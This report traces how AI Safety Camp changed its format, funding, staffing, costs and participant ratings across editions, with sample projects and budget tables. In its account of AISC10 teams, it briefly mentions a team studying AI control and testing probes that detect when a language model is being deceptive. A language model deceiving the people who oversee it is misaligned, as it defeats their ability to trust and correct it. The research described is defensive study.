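The team coordinator makes sure meetings happen and checks members' progress on their tasks. In most teams this takes little time, and the coordinator otherwise works as an ordinary member. A lead can also be the coordinator. In the template, the organisers remind leads that they keep the final responsibility either way. If a lead hands over the scheduling and it doesn't get done, the lead has to step in.

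Team members work on the project under the guidance of the lead and the coordinator, join a weekly meeting and keep in touch between meetings. Leads choose them for skills the project needs, which may have little to do with AI research. Marcel Mir, for example, joined an AISC9 team straight after a master's degree in technology law. The team was designing a way for AI companies to disclose their training data, and he worked on fitting it to EU law. The project grew into a submission to a consultation by the EU's AI Office, and Mir returned to lead an AISC10 project on gaps in the law.

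Larger teams divide the work more formally. For AISC11, the lead of a project on improving safety tests wanted a research manager, three researchers, three people to build software tools and one to persuade others to use them. The research manager would do a coordinator's job on a larger scale.

### Fourteen weeks with little supervision

At the opening weekend, people meet their teammates and talk one to one with other participants. After that, the organisers require only a weekly team meeting and a minimum number of hours, which was ten a week in AISC11.

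Teams have used this freedom in different ways. According to AI Safety Camp's summary of the AISC10 results, one team wanted to work on AI control, meaning ways to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. Control experiments require a lot of software to be built first, so the team began with a smaller project, testing whether simple probes can tell when a language model is being deceptive. By mid-February, about six weeks after starting, they had submitted a paper to a workshop. They spent the next two months on further tests, then began the control work.

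Another team, which studied how language models represent concepts, split into an American and a European half. The Americans mostly did individual projects and met once a week to discuss them. Abram Demski's team was more like a class, with a talk from him nearly every week. Demski studies when an AI that can rewrite itself would keep the properties that make it safe. He also met one-on-one with each of his four members and co-wrote a paper with two of them.

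Nor did every lead keep to the normal team size. A project on how transformers learn to solve differential equations lists 23 people.

Once the teams start, the organisers still run the opening weekend and the final presentations and deal with general questions. Unlike the organisers of the residential camps, they don't plan the participants' days, help teams look for advisors or run sessions for teams that get stuck.

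In a comment on AI Safety Camp's EA Forum copy of the AISC11 appeal, Ellen wrote that organisers spend more than half their time on general communication and logistics. Feedback on proposals may take fewer hours over the whole cycle, but it can still be the main bottleneck because it all falls within a few weeks in autumn and only someone who knows the research can give it.

### Final talks, and teams that carry on

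Each edition ends with presentations, which the organisers have gradually opened to outsiders. AISC8's teams presented to one another at a final online weekend. For AISC9, the organisers invited anyone to join the talks on Zoom. Each talk lasted ten minutes, and they ran in blocks of five or six, with smaller rooms afterwards for questions.

The organisers asked all AISC10 teams to present at an online unconference held from 18 to 21 April 2025, where anyone could add a talk or discussion to the schedule. The event's organiser, who also helped run the camp, described it in *MAISU Minimal AI Safety Unconference* as both part of AISC and separate from it. The camp planned another online conference for AISC11. An open event gives teams a chance to get feedback from people outside the camp. Habryka had worried about the lack of such feedback in 2019.

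Teams may continue after the official end for as long as they want. The organisers advise people not to commit to this when they join, and to continue only if they find that they work well together.

AI Standards Lab, which writes standards for AI regulation, is the best-funded example of a project that continued. It most likely grew out of the AISC8 project on policy proposals for regulating high-risk AI, which Koen Holtman led. In the AISC11 fundraiser, Ellen listed $594,000 in grants to that project from four funders, more than two fifths of the $1.4 million he counted for projects from all editions. Ariel Gil, who took part in AISC8 and now works at the lab, thought the camp was a good place to start such work because volunteers can produce the first results, which then make it easier to raise money. He also expected some projects to fail, and Ellen's list supports this, since most projects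 don't appear on it.

### One project, from proposal to result

Chris Leong's AISC10 project on wise AI advisors illustrates the whole procedure. Linsefors left open the question of what happens when leads let their teams help decide what to do, and the project also provides one answer to it.

Leong already met the experience requirement because he had participated in 2020. Under the AISC10 call, leads had to apply by 22 September 2024 and finish revising by 20 October. The organisers published the accepted projects in the last week of October.

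In his published summary, Leong argued that AI is becoming more capable much faster than people are becoming wiser. He wanted to pick people who seemed wise and train AI advisors to imitate them. Techniques such as debate between several AI agents might then make the advisors better than the people they imitated. More ambitiously, if the advisors made people wiser, later advisors would have wiser people to learn from.

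He was open to recruits with technical skills, conceptual skills or a talent for explaining things. He let them choose any project on wise advisors trained by imitation, and warned that they would need to work more independently as a result. He ruled out other ways of training a wise AI, except as a comparison.

Team applications closed on 17 November, and leads had until 22 December to choose their teams. Leong chose Matt Hampton, Chris Cooper and Richard Kroon, and the team of four started with the opening weekend on 11 and 12 January 2025.

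Leong later wrote that the weekly meetings kept him working when he would otherwise have put things off. His teammates found useful reading he would have missed and came up with ideas he would never have considered. By the end, he had decided to look at wise AI advisors in general, not only those trained by imitation, and to use his background in movement building to help develop a field around the subject.

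So the one firm limit in Leong's plan didn't last. The team reported that it had explored why AI wisdom was needed as a research direction and had proposed next steps. Its summary doesn't mention a trained advisor. The project fell short of its published plan, and people who joined to build something may have been disappointed. But Leong left with a clearer idea of what to work on, and he considered leading the project even more valuable than taking part in 2020. He thought it might have helped him get a technical AI governance fellowship. This is his own account, written when he donated to the camp, and his teammates' views aren't on record.

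Will Petillo's project in the same edition had a narrower aim, which was to write a blog post on simulator theory and its implications for AI safety. Simulator theory is the view that a language model is best understood as a simulator that can play many characters. The five team members reportedly stayed close to this plan. They compared the simulator view with the more familiar ideas of AI as a tool or as an agent, and looked at which kinds of training push a model towards each.

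Two projects are too few to show that a definite plan works better than an open one. Petillo's project also had an easier goal, since a team can more easily write an explanatory post in three months than train a new kind of advisor.

Petillo then led another project in AISC11, which modeled possible routes to an international treaty that would pause AI development. Sean Herrington, who had been on Petillo's AISC10 team, also led a project in AISC11. AI Safety Camp describes it as a search for the smallest set of assumptions that would imply human extinction by AI.

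### How the organisers adjusted the model

AISC8 planned to start teamwork on 4 March, only three days after the deadline for answering the last applicants (AI Safety Camp, 2023). From AISC9, when project leads replaced the organisers as first reviewers of applications, recruitment finished before the new year.

The August 2024 call for leads for AISC10 was still for "Research Leads", but that autumn's project list named a "Project Lead" for each project. The organisers gave no reason, though the new title better suits someone who runs a writers' circle or a protest campaign. The camp's stated purpose changed in a similar way. In the AISC9 call, it was to ensure that future AI is safe. By AISC11, it was to ensure that future AI systems are "either reasonably safe or not built at all".

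The second half of that phrase reflects a division that began with AISC9. Ellen considers the control problem unsolvable and is interested only in projects that would stop or slow AI development, while Linsefors thinks alignment is probably possible but needs more time. They therefore split the edition into two streams, with Ellen running "do not build uncontrollable AI" and Linsefors running "everything else". Each could accept projects without the other's agreement.

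In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, Ellen wrote that he takes projects that have a well-defined aim of helping to pause or stop AI and that respect other communities' concerns about it. His stream has stayed small. In its December 2023 appeal, AI Safety Camp hoped to grow from four such projects to fifteen in the next edition if it had the money. According to Ellen, the camp hosted about five in each of 2024 and 2025, and AISC11 listed five among its 27 projects.

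By AISC11, Robert Kralisch was coordinating the conceptual and technical projects and Ellen those in the "Stop/Pause AI" stream. Kralisch had led a project in AISC8, an earlier project-led edition, before joining the organisers. Linsefors stepped back to become an advisor. Austin Chen, who was making a small donation, asked whether organisers were leaving because the camp lacked funding, and whether funders were holding back because it lacked organisers. Linsefors replied that she still thought the camp was great but was tired of organising, because she stops feeling inspired by an event after running it a few times.

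### What the money allowed

In January 2023 people had to apply to join AISC8 teams without knowing whether they would be paid, because a grant the organisers had thought certain had fallen through. Another funder was considering a replacement. If it agreed, team members could claim at least $500 a month, and up to $2,000 if they worked full-time.

The organisers ran AISC9 as volunteers, with $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that they could spend only on stipends. They planned for about sixty participants and offered $1,000 to each team member and $1,500 to each lead who wanted it. They couldn't reimburse software or cloud computing costs. More than twice as many people took part as planned, and by the end of the edition all or nearly all of the stipend money was gone.

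The organisers' next concern was whether they could afford to run the camp at all. Under the cheapest budget in their December 2023 appeal, two organisers would have done the minimum to start the programme, without supporting teams during their projects or taking time to evaluate and improve the camp. A month later, with $7,000 pledged, they described a smaller plan in which, for another $21,000, they might help leads get started over the first two and a half months and leave the rest to them. If that period began when lead applications opened in September, their help would have ended at about the time team applications closed.

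In a project-led edition the organisers do most of their work before January, so they can drop the later months and still have teams. That would have made no sense at a residential camp, where the organisers' biggest job and most of the costs came at the end. The camp didn't have to drop those months, because donors gave enough to pay Linsefors and Ellen for AISC10. It also raised $65,500 on Manifund in the year before its next appeal.

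In that appeal, for AISC11, Ellen set out four sizes of camp:

| Money raised | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 projects, without a full programme |
| $40,000 | A full edition with 25 projects |
| $70,000 | A third organiser and 35 projects |
| $300,000 | Stipends and 40 projects |

At the two lower funding levels, almost all the money would go to pay Ellen and Kralisch. The organisers expected to have about $21,000 left from earlier editions. With $40,000 more, Ellen and Kralisch would each earn $30,500, a little over four months' pay at the rate in the 2023 budget. With $15,000 more, they would each earn $18,000, enough to support projects in their own fields or hold an informal event for former participants. The number of projects therefore depended on how many months of the organisers' work the funding would cover.

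The appeal raised $45,115, and AISC11 opened with 27 public projects, five fewer than Ellen had counted for AISC10 and very close to the number he had said $40,000 would fund. The organisers had estimated from rising demand that they could fill forty projects, so a lack of money probably kept the edition small. A shortage of good proposals could also explain its size, but the organisers haven't published how many people applied to lead an AISC11 project.

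The format may have made it harder for the camp to raise money. In the discussion under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund explained why they had recommended against a grant, probably for AISC8. Because the camp now relied so heavily on its leads, the evaluator had mostly judged the leads and their teams, and was unexcited by almost all of them. They had considered funding only the few teams they liked. Linsefors later guessed that the change of structure had led "Oli", presumably Oliver Habryka, to judge the camp more by its projects. She added that the camp's openness produces both the projects he likes and the ones he doesn't. The public list that helps applicants choose a team also shows funders the projects they dislike.

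A commenter on the AISC11 appeal suggested getting round this by letting donors pay for only some of the projects. Ellen was reluctant. He wrote that much of the organisers' time goes on work that serves every team, and that separate stipend funds would be a burden to administer. He also said the organisers had tended not to allow this before because it could cause conflict among them. That doesn't match their December 2023 offer to earmark donors' money "for whatever you want". Perhaps nobody had taken up the offer, or the organisers had changed their minds.

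The organisers say stipends help keep people committed and spare young researchers from taking side jobs. Leong said his stipend reduced his stress about money and let him concentrate on the project. Williams thought it was reasonable to doubt whether stipends made sense, but he was sure the camp should pay its organisers. AISC9 offered stipends, and five of its projects still folded. It is impossible to say how many more would have folded without the money, because there is no similar edition without stipends to compare it with.

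The organisers did not have enough stipend money for everyone, so they prioritised project leads, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else. In AISC10, there was no money for the last group. When the organisers called for AISC11 leads, they had no stipend money. They said that if they received a grant around the start of October, they would pay only participants living in low-income countries.

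## What the changes did to size, cost and participants' experience

Six organisers ran the first camp for 20 people, while three ran AISC10 for about 187. The figures below come mostly from AI Safety Camp's overview of its editions, with a few corrections.

| Edition | Team applicants | Participants | Teams | Organisers | Recorded cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 31 | 20 | 5 | 6 | €579 |
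| AISC2 | 57 | 27 | 10 | 6 | €547 |
| AISC3 | 69 | 28 | 9 | 8 | €750 |
| AISC4 | 36 | 24 | 6 | 7 | $465 |
| AISC5 | 39 | 22 | 6 | 5 | $463 |
| AISC6 | 229 | 45 | 13 | 4 | $67 |
| AISC7 | By invitation | 12 | 3 | 2 | About $2,000 |
| AISC8 | 219 | 79 | 14 | 3 | $383 |
| AISC9 | 240 | 146 | 26 | 2 | $770 |
| AISC10 | 418 | 187 | 31 | 3 | No usable figure |
| AISC11 | Not published | Not published | 27 | 2 | Not published |

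From AISC8 on, the participant counts include both team members and project leads, because everyone on a team counted as a participant in the earlier editions. The AISC8 total leaves out 38 external collaborators. The team counts for AISC5, AISC8 and AISC9 come from the organisers' posts, which are more reliable for these counts than the overview. For AISC11, the table gives the number of public projects, because nobody seems to have published how many people applied or took part.

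Going online did not by itself make the camp bigger, as AISC4 and AISC5 were both smaller than the Prague or Madrid camps. The number of participants doubled in AISC6, when the camp first published a list of problems, and grew again in each project-led edition.

AISC8 had slightly fewer team applicants than AISC6 but grew by accepting a larger share of them. The organisers accepted 21% of applicants for AISC6, while project leads accepted 37% for AISC8 and 65% for AISC9, a rate that made AISC9 about as easy to get into as the Prague camp. The share fell to 41% for AISC10 because applications rose much faster than places.

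In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors gives slightly different numbers for AISC10 (192 accepted out of 420) and says she is proud of the relatively high acceptance rate. She didn't want to turn people away just to make the camp more prestigious. The organisers couldn't give hundreds of team applicants personal feedback, but they introduced rejected applicants who lived near each other and had agreed to it, and collected links to local AI safety groups for them.

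The online format also lost some of its early advantage in attendance. Almost everyone accepted for AISC5 and AISC6 took part, but about 20% of the team members accepted for AISC8 and about 22% for AISC9 never joined. The share fell to 10% for AISC10. People can easily accept an online place, and perhaps they also give it up more readily when a job or a degree gets in the way.

### How many people were in AISC9

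The organisers have given four different figures for the size of AISC9. In January 2024, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* gave 130 participants. When the edition ended in April, AI Safety Camp reported 159. Ellen called it a "150-participant edition" in a comment under *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, and the overview lists 122 team members.

The 122 almost certainly excludes the 24 leads, because the overview compares it with AISC8's 65 team members, a figure that excludes leads. Adding the leads gives 146. According to a note in the overview, four late applicants also joined projects. If the 122 doesn't include them, the total is 150, which matches Ellen's figure.

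The 159 is harder to explain. It equals the 130 from January plus one lead for each of the 29 advertised projects, so the January figure may have left out the leads, but the match could be a coincidence. The 159 may also include outside helpers, since the organisers stopped listing external collaborators separately that year. These helpers are hard to count because one person can help two projects. For example, the AISC8 summaries (AI Safety Camp, 2023) list Jonathan Claybrough as both a team member on the policy project and an external collaborator on a project about how AI could become uncontrollable.

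The comparisons below use 146 because it is the only total that counts people in the same way as the figures for AISC8 and AISC10. The overview also gives 108 team members "leaving camp". This is probably the number still there at the end, which would mean that 14 of the 122 dropped out.

### Who does the work

AISC1 had about three participants for each organiser, AISC6 had eleven, and AISC9 had 73. The AISC9 ratio ranges from 61 to 80 depending on the participant count used, but on any count its two organisers ran an edition many times the size of the first.

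The comparison is a little unfair to the early organisers, who often did research at the camp as well. It also leaves out the leads, who now choose the teams and plan the work. If leads count as staff, AISC9 had 26 staff for 122 team members, or 4.7 team members each. The ratio was 3.8 in AISC8 and 4.6 in AISC10, fairly close to the first camp's 3.3. The project-led editions therefore still relied on staff, but recruited most of them from among the participants for a few months at a time.

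Participants in AISC8 and AISC9 don't seem to have felt neglected, even with only two organisers. Their rating of communication and information, which had dipped in AISC6, recovered to 4.41 out of 5 in AISC8 and 4.50 in AISC9. They rated the application process about 4.4 in both editions, slightly below AISC6. Everyone who answered had been accepted, so these scores don't reflect the experience of applicants who weren't.

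### What the recorded costs leave out

Going by the last column of the table, a place at AISC9 cost more than a place at Gran Canaria, but the money was spent differently. The residential camps were free to attend and their organisers were volunteers, so most of the money must have gone on lodging, food and the venue. At AISC9, nearly all the money went to participants as stipends.

AISC6 looks the cheapest because its figure covers only operations. The organisers had received $85,000 for AISC6 and the retreat together, and they spent about $3,000 on AISC6's operations and about $24,000 on the retreat. Neither entry accounts for the remaining sum of nearly $58,000. The camp may have paid some of it to the organisers or kept it for later.

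Operating costs fell further in the next two editions, to $683 for AISC8 and $160 for AISC9. The $160, about a dollar per person, probably paid for a subscription to Gatheround, a video-call service. By this measure, moving online removed almost all the cost of running a camp, because teams could do most of their work with shared documents and chat.

The organisers also divided by different numbers of people. Dividing the AISC8 costs by 82 gives the $383 figure, and those 82 would be the 65 team members, the 14 leads and perhaps the three organisers. The $770 for AISC9 is correct only if they divided by the 122 team members and left out the leads, many of whom had received stipends. Dividing by all 146 people gives about $642. Not everyone received the average, since at $1,000 each the stipend money could have paid at most 93 of the 122 team members, even if no lead had taken any.

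#### Paying the organisers

The biggest omission is the organisers' pay. The only edition with a full account of its spending is AISC10, for which Ellen published a final report:

| Spending on AISC10 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salaries for three organisers | $110,000 |
| Stipends for leads and low-income participants | $76,000 |
| Reimbursements to teams | $2,000 |
| Software subscriptions | $1,000 |
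| Total | $189,000 |

This comes to about $1,010 for each of the 187 participants, and 58% of it was organisers' pay. The true cost may be a little lower, because the $110,000 for organisers may include some pay for AISC9. Ellen wrote in 2024 that he had found money for back pay as well as for AISC10 salaries.

AISC9 probably cost about the same per person, if the organisers' unpaid work is included. The cheapest budget in AI Safety Camp's December 2023 appeal included $56,000 for two organisers, at $7,000 a month each. Linsefors and Ellen did at least that much work on AISC9. Adding $56,000 to the recorded costs gives a total of almost $150,000, or about $1,025 for each of the 146 people.

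There is no equivalent estimate for the residential camps, because the organisers didn't record their hours. The first camp, in Gran Canaria, had unpaid organisers and cost about $700 per participant at the 2018 exchange rate. To match the AISC10 figure, it could have spent only about $6,000 on all six organisers together, less than one of them would have earned in a month at the later rate. They had worked on the camp for months, so paying them would almost certainly have made it cost more per person than AISC10, even though AISC10 also paid stipends.

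A larger edition also spreads the organisers' pay over more people. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a former participant asked whether salaries were the only expense, and Linsefors confirmed that they were most of it. She explained that if the camp paid her enough to live frugally for the rest of the year, she could run another one. Otherwise she would need a different main income and couldn't promise to be available. Someone new would need more hours to do the same job. Donors are therefore paying partly to keep experienced organisers, which costs about the same for a hundred participants as for two hundred.

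Claims about how cheap the camp is depend on which costs they include. Another commenter in that discussion, who had taken part in the 2021–22 edition, guessed without giving figures that the camp was about fifty times cheaper than MATS. MATS would then cost about $3,400 a place if the comparison uses the $67 recorded for AISC6, or about $50,000 if it uses the full cost of AISC10.

The same post gives an early estimate from Arb Research that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. At $1,000 a person, that would be one researcher for every 12 to 30 participants. Ellen advised taking the assessment "with a grain of salt", partly because one person at Arb had taken part in early editions. The estimate also predates project leads, so it may not apply to the later editions.

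### Hours of work

The first camp's programme left at most 56 hours for research at the venue, assuming eight-hour days. If participants worked the five to ten hours a week that the founders had planned, the six weeks of preparation added 30 to 60 hours, for a total of about 85 to 115. If their preparation was as slack as the Prague camp's, many probably did less.

The equivalent for a project-led edition is 150 hours at ten hours a week, or 75 at AISC9's minimum of five. The 150 is the upper end because it assumes that people work ten hours in each of the fifteen weeks, including the opening and closing ones.

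A sceptical commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* estimated that an AISC8 team had spent 24 person-weeks on a post about "soft optimization" (AI that doesn't pursue its goal to the utmost), assuming that four people worked half-time for twelve weeks. A member of the team replied that it was more like 12 to 15 person-weeks, and that they had personally worked about ten hours a week. At that rate, each member would have worked about 120 hours over twelve weeks, only slightly more than the first camp probably required.

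The total amount of work may have changed little, or increased by about half where people kept up ten hours a week. The bigger difference is how the hours are spread. One team member wrote that working part-time "was difficult for me" and asked readers to consider this when judging the research. Linsefors similarly said in 2025 that she didn't think three months of part-time work was much, especially since a team has to spend some of it getting to know each other and learning to work together. Residential teams had to do this too, but they could do some of it during meals.

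### Satisfaction and productivity

These are the average ratings from the feedback forms, out of 5 unless the cell says otherwise:

| Edition | Forms returned | Camp overall | Own productivity | Would recommend | Would ask a teammate for help | Would ask someone from another team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 20 of 20 | 4.75 | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| AISC2 | 21 of 27 | 4.76 | Not asked | 4.71 | Not asked | Not asked |
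| AISC3 | 25 of 28 | 4.46 | Not asked | 4.58 | Not asked | Not asked |
| AISC4 | 19 of 24 | 3.83 | 3.33 | 8.44 of 10 | 4.33 | 3.28 |
| AISC5 | 18 of 22 | 4.16 | 3.32 | 8.21 of 10 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| AISC6 | 19 of 45 | 4.16 | 3.53 | 8.68 of 10 | 4.21 | 2.74 |
| AISC8 | 34 of 79 | 3.88 | 3.50 | 7.56 of 10 | 4.06 | 2.50 |
| AISC9 | 44 of 146 | 4.05 | 3.48 | 8.30 of 10 | 4.11 | 2.50 |

The AISC5 averages also include one outside collaborator. AISC7 and AISC10 are missing because neither has ratings of its own.

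Participants rated all three residential camps higher than any online edition. Madrid scored lowest of the three. At Prague, 16 of the 21 people who returned the feedback form gave the camp a 5, and the other five gave it a 4.

When the camp moved online, the organisers stopped asking participants how they felt about the camp and asked how satisfied they were with it. The new wording could explain some of the drop after Madrid. But they reworded the question about information in a similar way at the same time, and that score hardly moved (4.62 to 4.56), so asking about satisfaction doesn't necessarily lower scores. The timing of the forms could also matter. Participants at Gran Canaria filled theirs in on the day they left, after ten days of living together, when people tend to feel warmly towards a place. Online participants look back on months of fitting a project around other commitments.

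In the discussion under the AISC11 fundraiser, Ellen said he considered AISC3 and AISC4 the lowest-quality editions. He had been burned out during AISC3, which the organisers ran across rooms in a Spanish hotel, and AISC4 had to switch to video calls at short notice. The ratings agree with him, as AISC3 scored lowest of the residential camps and AISC4 lowest of all. His account also offers a reason for Madrid's poor reputation, which the overview doesn't explain. He said that the organisers ran both on a "shoestring budget", but that doesn't fit AISC4, which spent barely a quarter of the money they had raised for Toronto.

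Participants' satisfaction with their own productivity stayed between 3.32 and 3.53, whether they worked over ten days of calls or several months, and whether they, a mentor or a lead had proposed the topic. The organisers hoped that better-planned projects would help, but none of these changes seems to have made people feel much more productive.

The organisers didn't ask about this at the residential camps, so no comparison is possible. In the feedback AISC published from the Prague camp, one participant described it as among the most productive ten days of their life, and another said they had not been so productive in months. A third said their team "did not work super hard" and wondered whether the surroundings had encouraged them to relax.

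#### The dip in AISC8

Participants' average willingness to recommend the camp fell by more than a point in AISC8, the first project-led edition, and then mostly recovered. One unhappy person can't explain the drop, because with 34 forms, a single answer of 1 instead of 9 would lower the average by only about a quarter of a point. Either several people were very disappointed, or many were slightly less enthusiastic.

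The drop is odd because participants felt as productive as those in AISC6. Their overall satisfaction also fell, but by less. They had joined without knowing whether they would receive a stipend, and the organisers were running the format for the first time. Each team also depended more on one person than before. In AISC8's final summaries, a team of eleven working on tools for writing and thinking with language models reported that its lead had fallen ill at the start and often had to put other commitments first. The team still carried out six small projects.

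AISC9 offered stipends from the beginning, required fewer hours and finished recruiting before the new year. Any of these could have raised the score, as could the organisers' experience from the year before. Different people also gave the ratings each time, and only 30% of AISC9 participants returned the form, compared with everyone at Gran Canaria, so the recent averages may be too high.

Prague is the only camp whose individual scores are public, and answers there typically differed from the average by up to about a point. With that much variation and so few forms, a gap of 0.2 between two editions could easily be chance, and the changes in productivity are all about that small.

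### Less contact between teams

Participants' willingness to ask someone outside their team for help, shown in the last column of the table, fell much more, from 3.28 in AISC4 to 2.50 in AISC8. It dropped or stayed level in every edition in between and since. The total drop is nearly three times the difference that chance would typically produce with that many forms, so it is unlikely to be chance. Their willingness to ask a teammate was 4.00 in AISC5 and above 4 in every other edition.

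The growing number of strangers only partly explains the falling score. The score fell between AISC4 and AISC5, which were about the same size, but people no longer spent ten days in calls together. It then stayed at 2.50 between AISC8 and AISC9, although the number of participants nearly doubled. The projects had also become more varied, so people on other teams may have been less able to help. The organisers never asked the question at a residential camp, so the ratings can't show how much contact was lost in the move online, only that it fell afterwards.

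Linsefors, who saw both formats, wrote in 2025 that the camp's networking side "was weakened" when it moved online, because teams interacted less. The organisers tried to make up for this with activities, but most participants were too busy with their own project and the rest of their lives to join in. She didn't list the activities or say how many people came.

Her explanation makes sense given how few hours part-time participants have. People at a venue eat, walk and share rooms with members of other teams whether or not they plan to. For someone with ten hours a week for the camp, a one-hour social call takes a tenth of that time, and they can't expect much from it if few others turn up.

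This is a loss by the organisers' own standards, since Linsefors ranked networking second among the ways the camp helps people, after learning by doing. She said she wouldn't design an event this way if networking were its main purpose. But she also saw an advantage in participants working with fewer people for months, because they find out what those people are like as colleagues. That could matter more than meeting many people to someone looking for a long-term collaborator.

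Some Prague participants thought teams kept too much to themselves, even though they shared a venue. They suggested pairing up teams and holding more one-to-one conversations, and one realised afterwards that they could have talked to other teams more, especially when tired. Still, of the sixteen answers on the form about the best thing, moment or insight of the camp, five were about conversations or one-to-one meetings with other participants.

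Madrid participants were less happy with the socialising than those at Prague, though the overview exaggerates the difference. At Prague, 3 on the scale meant "just right", and fourteen of the 21 chose it. At Madrid, 5 was the best score. To compare the two, the organisers converted Prague's average of 3 into a 5 and recorded a fall of 1.69. But four people at Prague had socialised less than they wanted and three more than they wanted, and the average hid this because their answers cancelled out. Scoring each answer by its distance from "just right" gives Prague about 4.2, which reduces the fall to about 0.9. People may have mixed less in a Madrid hotel than in a country house with a forest outside.

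A later grant for a team's project is a rough sign of lasting collaboration. Ellen's AISC11 fundraiser listed grants to projects from two of the 24 teams in the three residential camps, five of the 25 in AISC4 to AISC6, and three of about 40 in AISC8 and AISC9. The most recent teams had little time to apply, and funding was easier to get in some years than in others. But nothing in the list suggests that online teams were less likely to keep working together than teams that had met in person.
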